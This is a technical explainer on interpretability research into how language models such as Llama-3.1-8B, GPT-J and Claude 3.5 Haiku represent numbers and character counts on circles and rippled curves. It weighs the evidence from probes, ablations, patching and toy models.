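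In a standard residue system, the divisors share no factors, so each remainder adds new information. The model's periods do share factors, which makes their remainders partly redundant. Goodfire suggests that the small circles help because the large ones are imprecise, but considers the question somewhat open.

An ablation supports this explanation for the circle of period 2. Two of the 28 neurons track whether the sum is odd or even and push the output in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero in the month questions, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, as the candidate scores for 37 + 45 would suggest.

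### What this adds to the account of GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how GPT-J gets from the helices for two numbers to the helix for their sum. Feucht and colleagues explain much of that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They identify the neurons involved, which circle each group of neurons writes to, and a way for those neurons to multiply two inputs. Their results may also help explain why the helix for the sum fitted Llama-3.1-8B worse than GPT-J. Llama seems to use circles for the sum, but with more periods than the helix formula included, and its gates help build those circles.

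GPT-J has no gates, so its neurons can't multiply in this way, and the missing step in GPT-J itself remains unexplained.

Parts of the Llama account are also incomplete. Feucht and colleagues tried to steer the model toward a chosen sum by changing its position on the circles after layer 18, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, steering worked well on average but unevenly across prompts. It succeeded for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". They take this as a sign that the circles in this layer don't fully override what later layers compute. The Goodfire article calls the steering proof that the model uses these structures, but it mentions the enlarged circles in a footnote and describes the story there as incomplete. The ablations and the patching between tasks are better evidence because neither relies on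 such unnatural values.

The list of neurons is probably incomplete. When the researchers kept only the 28 listed neurons in the layer-18 MLP, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cutoff may have excluded neurons with long periods. They left the question of how the model converts 14 to February for future work. Llama-3.1-8B does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo a given number, so it probably doesn't convert months with a general procedure for finding remainders.

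These findings all come from one model, and Mistral 7B may work differently. Engels and colleagues found two seven-point circles in Mistral, one for the answer and one for the difference between the starting day and the duration. The product formula above leaves a difference term like this when the neurons don't cancel it completely, so the second circle is weak evidence that Mistral does add on the weekday circle.

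## Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

Llama-3.1-8B adds months on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, although nothing about a twelve-month year suggests those periods. GPT-J's helix also has these periods. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of language model and then trained their own on altered text to find out where the periods come from.

Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to each model's token embeddings for the integers and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and models such as Mamba and xLSTM, which carry a running memory through the text instead of relying on attention. The same peaks appeared in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. They also appeared without a model, when the researchers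 counted how often each number occurs in the training text and transformed the counts.

A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than others, so the counts of numbers in text jump at every multiple of 10. A single smooth wave can't reproduce these jumps, so a Fourier transform describes the repeating pattern as a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, which are 10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This may also be why Zhou and colleagues found a period of 2.5 in GPT-2-XL.

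Fu and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the spikes universal, because OLMo 2 32B, which Kadlčík and colleagues had studied earlier, shows little sign of them.

### Spikes and readable remainders

If the bare counts have spikes, then a spike in a model's embeddings could mean only that the model has picked up how common each number is. Fu and colleagues therefore separate two properties. The first, spectral convergence, is the presence of spikes. The second, geometric convergence, is that a linear probe can read a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. They score the probe with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

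κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

κ is given as a percentage, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. At T = 10, a κ of 85.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Their Theorem 1 relates the two properties. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for N numbers starting at 0, with N divisible by T. The Fourier component at frequency ν, and the total power at period T and its faster harmonics, are

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over all n

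Φ(T) = |F(1/T)|² + |F(2/T)|² + … + |F((T−1)/T)|²

Now sort the numbers into T groups by remainder and take each group's average embedding. Fu and colleagues prove that Φ(T)/N equals the average squared distance of these group averages from the overall average. The power therefore measures how far apart the groups' centres are, but it carries no information about how widely each group spreads around its centre. The theorem has two parts:

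1. If Φ(T) = 0, no linear probe can classify the remainders above chance.
2. For any T, however large Φ(T) is, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which no linear classifier beats chance by more than a margin ε, and ε can be as small as you like.

The first part is slightly overstated. Suppose three even numbers sit at −2, 1 and 1 on a line and three odd numbers all sit at 0. Both groups average 0, so the power at period 2 is zero, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly. The claim holds for logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues used, because the best fit ignores the embedding when equal-sized groups have the same average.

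The proof of the second part places every number on a single line. Write n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the full blocks of T below n, and set

e(n) = Ar + Bm

The table gives the positions of the numbers 0 to 7 when T = 2 and A = 1, for a small B and a larger one.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
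| m | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| e(n), B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| e(n), B = 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In both rows the odd numbers average exactly 1 more than the even ones, so the power at period 2 is 2 in both. With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie at or below 0.3 and the odd ones at or above 1, so a threshold between them classifies all eight correctly. With B = 1.5, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and the best threshold classifies only five of the eight correctly.

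A linear classifier can divide a line into at most T intervals, assigning one group to each. Every full run of T consecutive numbers inside an interval contains one number from each group, so the classifier gets only one of them right. Its accuracy on N numbers therefore can't exceed 1/T + (T − 1)/N. This limit falls as N grows, and is 10.9% for T = 10 and N = 1,000.

The theorem is about the power at a period, which is not quite the same as a visible spike. In this one-dimensional example, a larger B also raises the power at other periods, so the spike stands out less. Trained networks provide a more convincing case.

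### The same text, different networks

Fu and colleagues trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a tokenizer that gives each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. The transformer reached a κ of 96 at T = 2 and 85 at T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, reached 95 and 78. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance for every divisor, although its power at T = 10 was larger than the transformer's.

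The LSTM's groups have well-separated centres, but each group is stretched out so far that it overlaps the others. Fu and colleagues looked for the direction that best separates the remainders, measured by the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. This ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. A shallower LSTM did no better. But when they added residual connections, which let each layer add its output to a running vector as a transformer does, κ rose to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. They don't explain why this change helps.

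The optimizer, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, matters less. Replacing the newer Muon with the standard AdamW hardly changed the spikes. The switch lowered κ at T = 10 from 85.4 to 72.1 for the transformer and from 77.8 to 69.7 for Gated DeltaNet, but raised it from 76.7 to 80.1 for Mamba-2, another recurrent model.

### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues tested which patterns in text make remainders readable by keeping the transformer and the Muon optimizer fixed and changing either the training data or how much of it the model could process at once.

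| Change | What the model can still learn from | κ at T = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | everything | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per sequence | text and a few other numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | nearby text and numbers | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per sequence | text and one other number | 53.0 |
| One number per sequence | text around each number | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | adjacent tokens | 40.6 |
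| Numbers swapped between texts | the order of the numbers, but not their match with the text | 28.8 |
| Each number resampled at random | how common each number is | chance |

All of these models, including the last one, had nearly the same spikes. The frequency of each number is therefore enough to produce spikes, but not enough to make remainders readable.

Swapping the numbers keeps realistic runs of numbers but breaks their link to the words, while allowing only one number per sequence keeps the words but hides the other numbers. Each change leaves some of the structure, but neither comes near the original score, so the model must draw on both the surrounding words and the other numbers. Fu and colleagues don't identify which contexts matter, but possible candidates are prices, which often end in 9, and estimates, which often end in 0.

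They also fine-tuned the original model and the one with resampled numbers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the original learned much faster. This suggests that readable remainders are useful, but the resampled model had also lost everything else that text conveys about numbers, including which ones are larger.

Remainders for other divisors were harder to read. In the original model, κ was 34.9 for T = 4 and near zero for 3, 7 and 9. It was only 63.5 for T = 5, lower than for T = 10, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. This is probably because 2 and 7, which leave the same remainder, are on opposite sides of the period-10 circle, so a linear probe can't easily group them without a good period-5 circle.

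Base 10 may explain which periods come first, but it doesn't limit large models to 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues probed eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. All eight scored above 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10. Llama-3-8B also scored 99.8 for division by 3, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9.

### Which earlier claims rest on spectra alone

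Fu and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues, who studied modular addition, and Zhou and colleagues, who studied GPT-2-XL, inferred modular structure from spectra. This is fair as a warning about the method, but both groups also removed particular frequencies and saw performance drop. There is also causal evidence for the helix in GPT-J, from Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching, and for the circles in Llama-3.1-8B, from the ablations in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

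The evidence that these findings extend to other models is weaker. Zhou and colleagues took spikes in the embeddings of several other pretrained models as a sign that Fourier features are common. For GPT-J and Phi-2, they had only spectra and error patterns. They had no access to the internals of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, so they relied on the fact that nearly all of these models' addition errors were multiples of 10. Other mechanisms, such as a mistake in a single digit, could also produce such errors.

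Later evidence supports some of the extensions better than the original evidence did. For example, GPT-2-XL's embeddings scored 99.4 on Fu and colleagues' probe at T = 10. Štefánik and colleagues found that distances between number embeddings match across models much better than distances between randomly chosen tokens, which is evidence that the models share geometry as well as spikes. Neither result shows that a model uses the remainders.

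### Learning the periods from sums

Ordinary text is not the only source of these periods. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on nothing but addition, with numbers of up to nine digits. The tokenizer splits these into blocks of three digits, so 123,456 + 700,800 becomes two smaller sums. The right-hand blocks give 456 + 800 = 1,256, of which the model writes 256 and carries 1. The left-hand blocks give 123 + 700 + 1 = 824. In general, each block of the answer is

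c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

The models therefore have to compute remainders, even though the task is ordinary addition. They also use the same matrix to read number tokens and to score possible answers, so training them to get remainders right directly changes the embeddings. Periods that divide 1000 are useful, and since 1000 = 2³ × 5³, these include 2, 5 and 10. The models showed clear spikes and nearly perfect probe scores at all three periods with either optimizer.

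When every number and every sum fits in one token, sums never wrap around, so sums up to 999 are the same under ordinary addition as under addition modulo 1000 or 1111. Models trained on such sums had no consistent spikes, and their probe scores stayed near chance. One run generalised to new sums late in training, while another with the same optimizer but a different random start never did. Fu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing only the tokenizer on a six-digit addition task. The model learned the usual periods with three-digit tokens but none with six-digit tokens.

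This fits an earlier result. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on sums that fit in one token. The model developed no sharp spikes and reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the pretrained model. Its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small did much worse, at 54%, but with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings clearly contain something useful for addition, but the experiment replaced whole embeddings, so it doesn't establish that the periodic part was responsible.

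Changing the number base changes the periods. On six-digit addition, probes could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes in the frequency spectrum fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A remainder modulo 10 splits into independent remainders modulo 2 and 5, and a remainder modulo 15 splits into remainders modulo 3 and 5. A remainder modulo 16 doesn't split this way because 16 is a power of a single prime.

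The first two results are strong evidence that the base determines the periods. The explanation for base 16 seems incomplete. The last digit of a base-16 number still shows whether it is even, so a circle of period 2 or 16 could help, and the theorem doesn't explain why the model would fail to learn one. Testing other prime powers, such as base 9, would be useful.

### Circles from word co-occurrence

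Fu and colleagues' experiments identify the conditions under which readable remainders appear, but they don't derive the shape of the representation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, do this for months, years and places. They start with word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words appear near each other. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

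M(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j))]

where P(i, j) is how often the two occur together and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs. It is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would predict.

Suppose that for two months this depends only on the time between them, so that January and April have the same value as June and September. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of values unchanged. Any table with this symmetry is a sum of sine and cosine waves around the year, and training a word embedding approximately extracts the table's strongest components. Month m therefore gets the coordinates

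a₁cos(30m°), a₁sin(30m°), a₂cos(60m°), a₂sin(60m°), …

If co-occurrence declines smoothly as months get further apart, the slowest wave has the largest amplitude, and the months form a circle when plotted on the first two principal components. A range of years has a beginning and an end, so the same reasoning gives an open curve, with ripples from the faster waves. These predictions closely matched the shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The curve for years had kinks around the two world wars, where co-occurrence in Wikipedia doesn't depend only on the distance between years.

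When Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from their statistics, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. Other words still indicate the season, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "two" were not. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths for musical chords.

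The proofs apply to word embeddings, whose training is simple enough to solve, and the match with Gemma is an empirical finding. If co-occurrence only faded smoothly with distance, each faster wave would be weaker than the last, so smooth fading alone doesn't explain the spikes for numbers. But in the theory for cyclic sequences, a wave's strength depends on how strongly co-occurrence repeats at that period. If numbers 10 apart appear together more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart, the wave of period 10 should be stronger. This would connect the theory to Fu and colleagues' results, but Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states rather than integers in general.

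### Building the circles in by hand

A model need not learn these features from data. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) replaces each number with a single token and computes the number's position on a set of circles directly. The periods are powers of ten, with one circle per digit, so 37 gets a point on a circle of period 10 and another on a circle of period 100. The model outputs its answer in a similar form, and a fixed rule determines each digit by picking the nearest of ten points on a circle.

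A 38-million-parameter transformer with these embeddings reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition after 6,400 training examples, while ordinary tokenization needed 409,600, 64 times as many. FoNE was also the only method in the comparison to get every answer right on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

FoNE has no circles of period 2 or 5, so accurate addition doesn't require them when the period-10 circle is exact. Its advantage can't come from the circles alone, because the method also changes how many tokens a number takes and how the model produces each digit.

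## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its position in a line

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the current line, a count it uses to decide where lines should end. A model can look up the position of a written number such as 37 on the circles from its token, but the character count doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to compute it.

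### Text with a fixed width

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited length, with a line break wherever the next word would go past the limit. To predict such text well, a model must predict the line breaks. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, without their lengths or the line limit.

One of the researchers' main examples has a line width of 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum". The character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including the current token, is 42, so 8 characters remain. "aluminum" needs 9 with its space, so the model should break the line. If the atomic number were 50 instead, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

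To study this, Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks, and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. Their example is the Gettysburg Address at a width of 40. The first line has 34 characters, and adding the next word, "fathers", would make it 42. The second line has exactly 40, and adding the next word, "a", would also make it 42. From these two lines alone, the width must be 40 or 41.

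By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every line width. Even a model that knew the width exactly would make some mistakes, because it would also have to guess the next word. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* later wrapped web pages in the same way to look for similar representations in other models.

### Four descriptions of the count

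Each of Gurnee and colleagues' four descriptions of the character count gives a way to read the count from an activation.

| Description | How to read the count |
| --- | --- |
| Ten dictionary features | see which features are active, and how strongly |
| Six-dimensional subspace | project the activation into the subspace and compare it with others there |
| Curve in the subspace | find the point on the curve nearest to the projection |
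| 150 probes | compare the probabilities the probes assign to the counts from 1 to 150 |

The researchers started with probes and patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they had been trying to read quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned what to look for from the dictionary features of a crosscoder with 10 million features.

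Two features that were active on the word "called" seemed to respond to position. One was active at character counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other at 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers calculated every feature's average activity at each count and looked for features whose activity varied strongly and smoothly. In the early layers, they found ten that together cover the range. At most counts, two are active at once, one fading as the next grows stronger.

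This overlap suggested a curve, because as one feature fades and the next takes over, their sum moves gradually from one direction to the other. To see the curve without relying on the features, Gurnee and colleagues took the residual stream after layer 2 and, for each count from 1 to 150, averaged it over all tokens with that count. When they applied PCA to the 150 averages, six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated shape in the next three.

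The researchers then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged them the same way. The result closely followed the original curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. Ten directions are therefore enough to approximate all 150 points.

The 95% figure applies to averages, which hide most of the variation among tokens with the same count. The count is less precise for individual tokens. The 150 probes form a classifier that picks one count for each token, and its root mean squared error after layer 1 was 5 characters. That is about the length of a short word, so using this estimate to judge whether the next word fits would often give the wrong answer.

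### What the linear probe leaves open

The linear regression with an R² of 0.985 also used activations from after layer 1. A strongly curved representation could score as well as a straight one. Suppose the counts from 1 to 150 were evenly spaced around half a circle. A linear probe could measure each point's position along the diameter, which changes quickly in the middle of the range and slowly at the ends. That position would still predict the count with an R² of about 0.986.

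The 150 averages also vary along several perpendicular directions that the probe ignores, in a regular way that depends on the count. This is evidence that the counts don't lie on a straight line. If they did, a single component would capture nearly all the variance among the averages.

Karkada and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why linear probes do so well on curved codes. When word embeddings are made of waves, a linear probe can recover a word's position from the slowest few, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The approximation improves with each additional wave, and they confirmed this predicted improvement with probes that read years from embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

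### Removing the count and replacing it

Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests of whether Haiku uses the subspace. In the first, they set the subspace to zero at one early layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

The contrast between line breaks and other tokens is more informative than the comparison with a random subspace. A few random directions usually contain very little of an activation, so removing almost any meaningful subspace would do more damage. But if these directions also held general information about the text, removing them should have made the model worse at predicting ordinary words too. The researchers also argue that the subspace is unlikely to hold much else, because the count is active at almost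 every token and superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

Their other test changed the count instead of removing it. They took the "aluminum" example, where the count is 42, and substituted the average activation for some other count c:

new activation = old activation − average for count 42 + average for count c

This leaves everything specific to the prompt unchanged, including whatever the model has computed about the next word. If the new count is 35, for example, 15 characters should remain, so "aluminum" should fit.

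The researchers made the change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two words, "also" and "called", because both words carry information about position. They kept the two counts consistent by always setting the one for "also" 6 lower than the one for "called". Changing only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

This is good evidence that the subspace holds a count that later layers use, although it comes from a single prompt. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, because Gurnee and colleagues' test would work with any arrangement of the 150 averages that the later layers could read. They inserted measured averages, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted values computed from a formula into GPT-J.

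### Why the curve ripples

Each of the 150 probes responds most strongly to tokens with its own count. The response falls as the count moves away from this value, then partly recovers farther away. The same pattern, called ringing, appears in the average vectors for different counts and in the directions of the ten features. The average vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts farther apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts farther apart still are somewhat similar again.

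Gurnee and colleagues explain ringing with a toy model of 150 positions arranged in a circle, which avoids the complication of a first and last position. Ideally, each position's vector would be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but the toy model has only five.

Write the ideal similarities as a table, where the entry for positions i and j is

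X(i, j) = f(i − j)

and f is a narrow peak around zero. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the table's five largest eigenvectors, which are the patterns that account for most of it. Because the table looks the same from every position, these patterns are waves around the circle, as they were in Karkada and colleagues' analysis of the months. Here, the five largest are a constant, a cosine and sine that complete one cycle around the circle, and a cosine and sine that complete two.

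If the peak is very narrow, these five waves have almost equal strength. The similarity between two positions separated by an angle φ is then approximately

(1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5

The table compares this with the ideal and with an ordinary circle in two dimensions, where the similarity is cos φ.

| Angle between positions | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
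| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary circle | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

In five dimensions, the similarity between the representations of two positions drops faster with distance than on an ordinary circle, so positions are easier to tell apart. The similarity also falls below zero and comes back up, a pattern called ringing. This happens because a sharp peak needs both fast and slow waves, and without the fast ones, the slow ones don't cancel properly away from the peak.

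The same waves produce the ripples. The cosine and sine that complete one cycle trace a circle, and the pair that completes two cycles moves the curve back and forth in other directions, which looks like ripples on the circle in a three-dimensional plot.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how well waves describe the real curve by comparing them with PCA. Fourier components captured at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components. The researchers attribute the gap to the representation becoming coarser at higher counts, which regular waves don't capture.

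Gurnee and colleagues also found ripples in a simulation that doesn't use eigenvectors. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers had found in representations of colours, dates and years. The simulation suggests that ripples generally result from fitting many distinct points into a few dimensions. It doesn't show that training moves a language model's activations by similar attraction and repulsion. When Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations "optimal", they mean optimal in these simple models, not for the line-breaking task itself.

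### Ripples that PCA can create

Neuroscientists have learned to be cautious about waves in PCA plots. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss work by Shinn showing that PCA produces oscillating components from many kinds of smooth data, even when nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose several neurons produce the same bump of activity, but researchers record them in different sessions, so the bumps start at slightly different times. The real signal has one dimension, but PCA produces extra components because a slightly shifted bump is approximately the original bump plus a small multiple of its slope.

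The ten character-count features are also a series of overlapping bumps, so PCA would probably find waves in them whatever the model used them for. But the ringing in Haiku doesn't depend on PCA, since it also appears when researchers compare the original vectors. The substitution test is evidence that the model uses the six dimensions, whatever their shape.

The waves in Haiku also seem to have a different role from the circles in GPT-J. In GPT-J, the circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit, which is useful on its own for addition. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a comparable meaning for any single wave in Haiku's representation of the character count, and the waves are mainly a convenient way to describe a smooth curve.

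The one practical advantage of a curve made of waves is that a single rotation can move every count forward by the same amount. Most of the rippled curves from the simulation don't have this property, but Haiku's curve does, at least approximately. The model's attention heads use it to compare the character count with the line width.

### The case for more than one dimension

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that representing the counts along a single straight line would not give the model enough resolution. Activations are noisy, so two neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart for later layers to distinguish them. If the counts were evenly spaced along a line starting at zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1.

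Such long vectors are a problem because transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which removes most information about length and leaves the direction. Suppose an activation has a fixed part of length 10, and the count adds its own value in a perpendicular direction. Going from 10 to 20 characters turns the vector by 18°, but going from 140 to 150 turns it by only 0.3°. Moving the line that the activations lie on can distribute the angles more evenly, but they cannot add up to more than half a turn.

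A curve avoids this by keeping all the vectors at a similar length and giving them different directions. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which makes room for more distinct points. In 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested that models might, for the same reason, bend a feature manifold more than its basic shape requires.

If this argument is right, a quantity with a smaller range should need fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found this for the number of characters remaining, which they studied only for values below 40. Two components captured 92% of the variance.

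The early layers give little support to the argument, though. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, an R² of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about 5 characters, the same as the classifier's, so at this stage a probe that reads a single direction seems about as accurate as one that can use all of them. But the representation becomes sharper later. When the researchers trained new probes after each of the first four layers, each probe was similar to a narrower range of neighbours than in the layer before, and the ringing became stronger, as the toy model predicts for a more sharply curved code.

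Some evidence also suggests that a line can be useful. Todd and colleagues trained another model with a target that placed the character counts at even intervals along a line, and its line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 8.4 characters. This suggests that the benefits of a curve need direct testing, though it doesn't show that a line would be enough by itself, because the original model already had some representation of the count.

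### Wider ranges and place cells

Of the ten features, those for higher counts are active over wider ranges, and the probes show the same widening. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to number perception in people and animals, where the neural response to a larger number also covers a wider range of values. A simpler explanation may be that small errors accumulate as the line gets longer, since the model has to estimate the count from the lengths of the tokens.

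The researchers also compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that become active when the animal is in a particular location. As a mouse runs along a narrow track, its place cells become active one after another, much as the features do along a line of text. Image models have similar units. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes a model with about ten neurons that each respond to curves in a certain range of angles, although two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine, could represent the angle.

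Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy with the brain is imperfect. One important difference is that place cells are individual neurons, which researchers can record directly, while the ten features are directions that a crosscoder found in Haiku's activations. A crosscoder would tend to split a smooth curve into separate features even if the model had no such units.

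## How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the character count with the line width to find how much space is left, and then compare that space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues traced this computation mainly on the "aluminum" prompt, whose last line has 42 characters so far. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. "Aluminum" needs ten more characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it, so it fits only if the width is 52. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79.

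The researchers started with a graph of interacting dictionary features, like the one Lindsey and colleagues made for 36 + 59. In it, features for the character count and for the width of the previous line activate features for the number of characters remaining. Those features and features for the expected next word then activate features that predict a line break.

### Counting characters from tokens

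The model first needs the length of each token. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors of tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay around a circle with a ripple in a third direction. Attention heads in the first two layers use these lengths to count the characters in the line so far. The MLPs also contribute, but the heads affect the count about four times as much, so the researchers studied only the heads.

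A head can't simply add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Its attention weights always sum to one, so it computes an average instead of a total. The researchers describe a simple way around this. By default, the head puts all its attention on the last line break, and each later token takes a fixed share, α, away from it. The line break contributes nothing to the output. Each token contributes a vector in a fixed direction u, with a length proportional to its number of characters. After j tokens of lengths n₁ to nⱼ, the output is

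α · (n₁ + n₂ + … + nⱼ) · u = α · (character count) · u

If each word in the last line of the prompt forms one token with the space before it, the token lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 4, 5 and 7, which add up to 42. If α is 0.05, the seven tokens take 35% of the attention and the output has length 2.1. This design stops working after 1/α tokens, here 20, because no attention remains on the line break to shift to further tokens.

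The real heads also attend to the last line break, but they estimate the character count more than they add it up. Each head attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The attention left on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. The head's output converts this to characters at about four per token and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

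One head in the first layer, for example, attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. The table shows which counts the head's output makes more or less likely.

| What the head attends to | What this implies | Counts it raises | Counts it lowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the line break | at most about 3 tokens so far | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
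| tokens of fewer than 4 characters | about 8 short tokens | 10 to 35 | above 40 |
| tokens of 5 or more characters | about 8 long tokens | above 40 | 10 to 35 |

When this head divides its attention between the line break and other tokens, its output is a mixture of these. The word "called" is about the eighth token in its line, and most of the tokens before it are long, so this head should favour counts a little above 40.

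Other heads work the same way but move their attention off the line break earlier or later. The five most important heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, these scores would mean typical errors of about 11.5 and 7.5 characters. The second-layer heads do better partly because they can use the first layer's estimate as well as the token lengths.

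### Why straight outputs add up to a curve

Averaged over many prompts, each first-layer head's output moves along an almost straight line as the count grows, but the sum of the outputs is curved. The reason is that these heads have in effect only two kinds of input, the line break and ordinary text. If N is what a head outputs when it attends only to the line break, A is its average output for ordinary text, and w is the share of attention on the line break, then its output is

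w · N + (1 − w) · A

As the line gets longer, w falls from 1 to 0 and the head's output moves in a straight line from N to A. Each head has its own N and A, so its output moves in its own direction, and the timing also differs between heads. Suppose one head's output moves right between the 4th and 8th tokens, and another's moves up between the 8th and 16th. Their sum moves right and then up. If the two movements overlap in time, the corner becomes a bend, and more heads with other directions and timings add more bends. If all the outputs moved at the same time and rate, their sum would also move in a straight line.

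The second-layer heads' outputs are already curved because their inputs include the curve the first layer built. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curvature of a head's inputs limits the curvature of its output, so a strongly curved representation needs several heads. This is a little too strong as a general rule, since a single head could trace a curve by shifting its attention among three very different vectors. But it fits the first layer, where ordinary text looks much the same on average at any point in a line.

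### Rotating the count to meet the width

Haiku represents the line width at the line breaks. Features on each line-break token respond to the number of characters since the previous line break. The model seems to count these characters in much the same way, but with partly different heads, probably because attending to the last line break by default works differently when the current token is itself a line break.

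An attention head can then compare the current line's character count with the line width. Its query comes from the current token, which encodes the count, and its keys come from earlier tokens, including line breaks, which encode the widths. The researchers call a head that responds when the count nears the width a boundary head. In the first graph they computed, the strongest match in one such head was between a query feature for counts of 35 to 50 and a key feature for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters.

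To see how the comparison works, suppose that the count i and the width k are positions on the same circle, with an angle of θ per character. As in the Clock algorithm's scores, the dot product of their vectors is

cos θ(k − i)

This is largest when i equals k, but by then the line is already full. A more useful signal would come a few characters earlier. The head multiplies the two vectors by its query and key matrices before it takes the dot product, and these matrices can rotate the count forward by ε characters. The score becomes

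cos θ(k − i − ε)

and peaks when exactly ε characters remain. It depends only on the difference between the width and the count, so the same head works for lines of any width. The Clock algorithm also adds by rotating, but there the second number determines the angle, while here the head's weights fix it.

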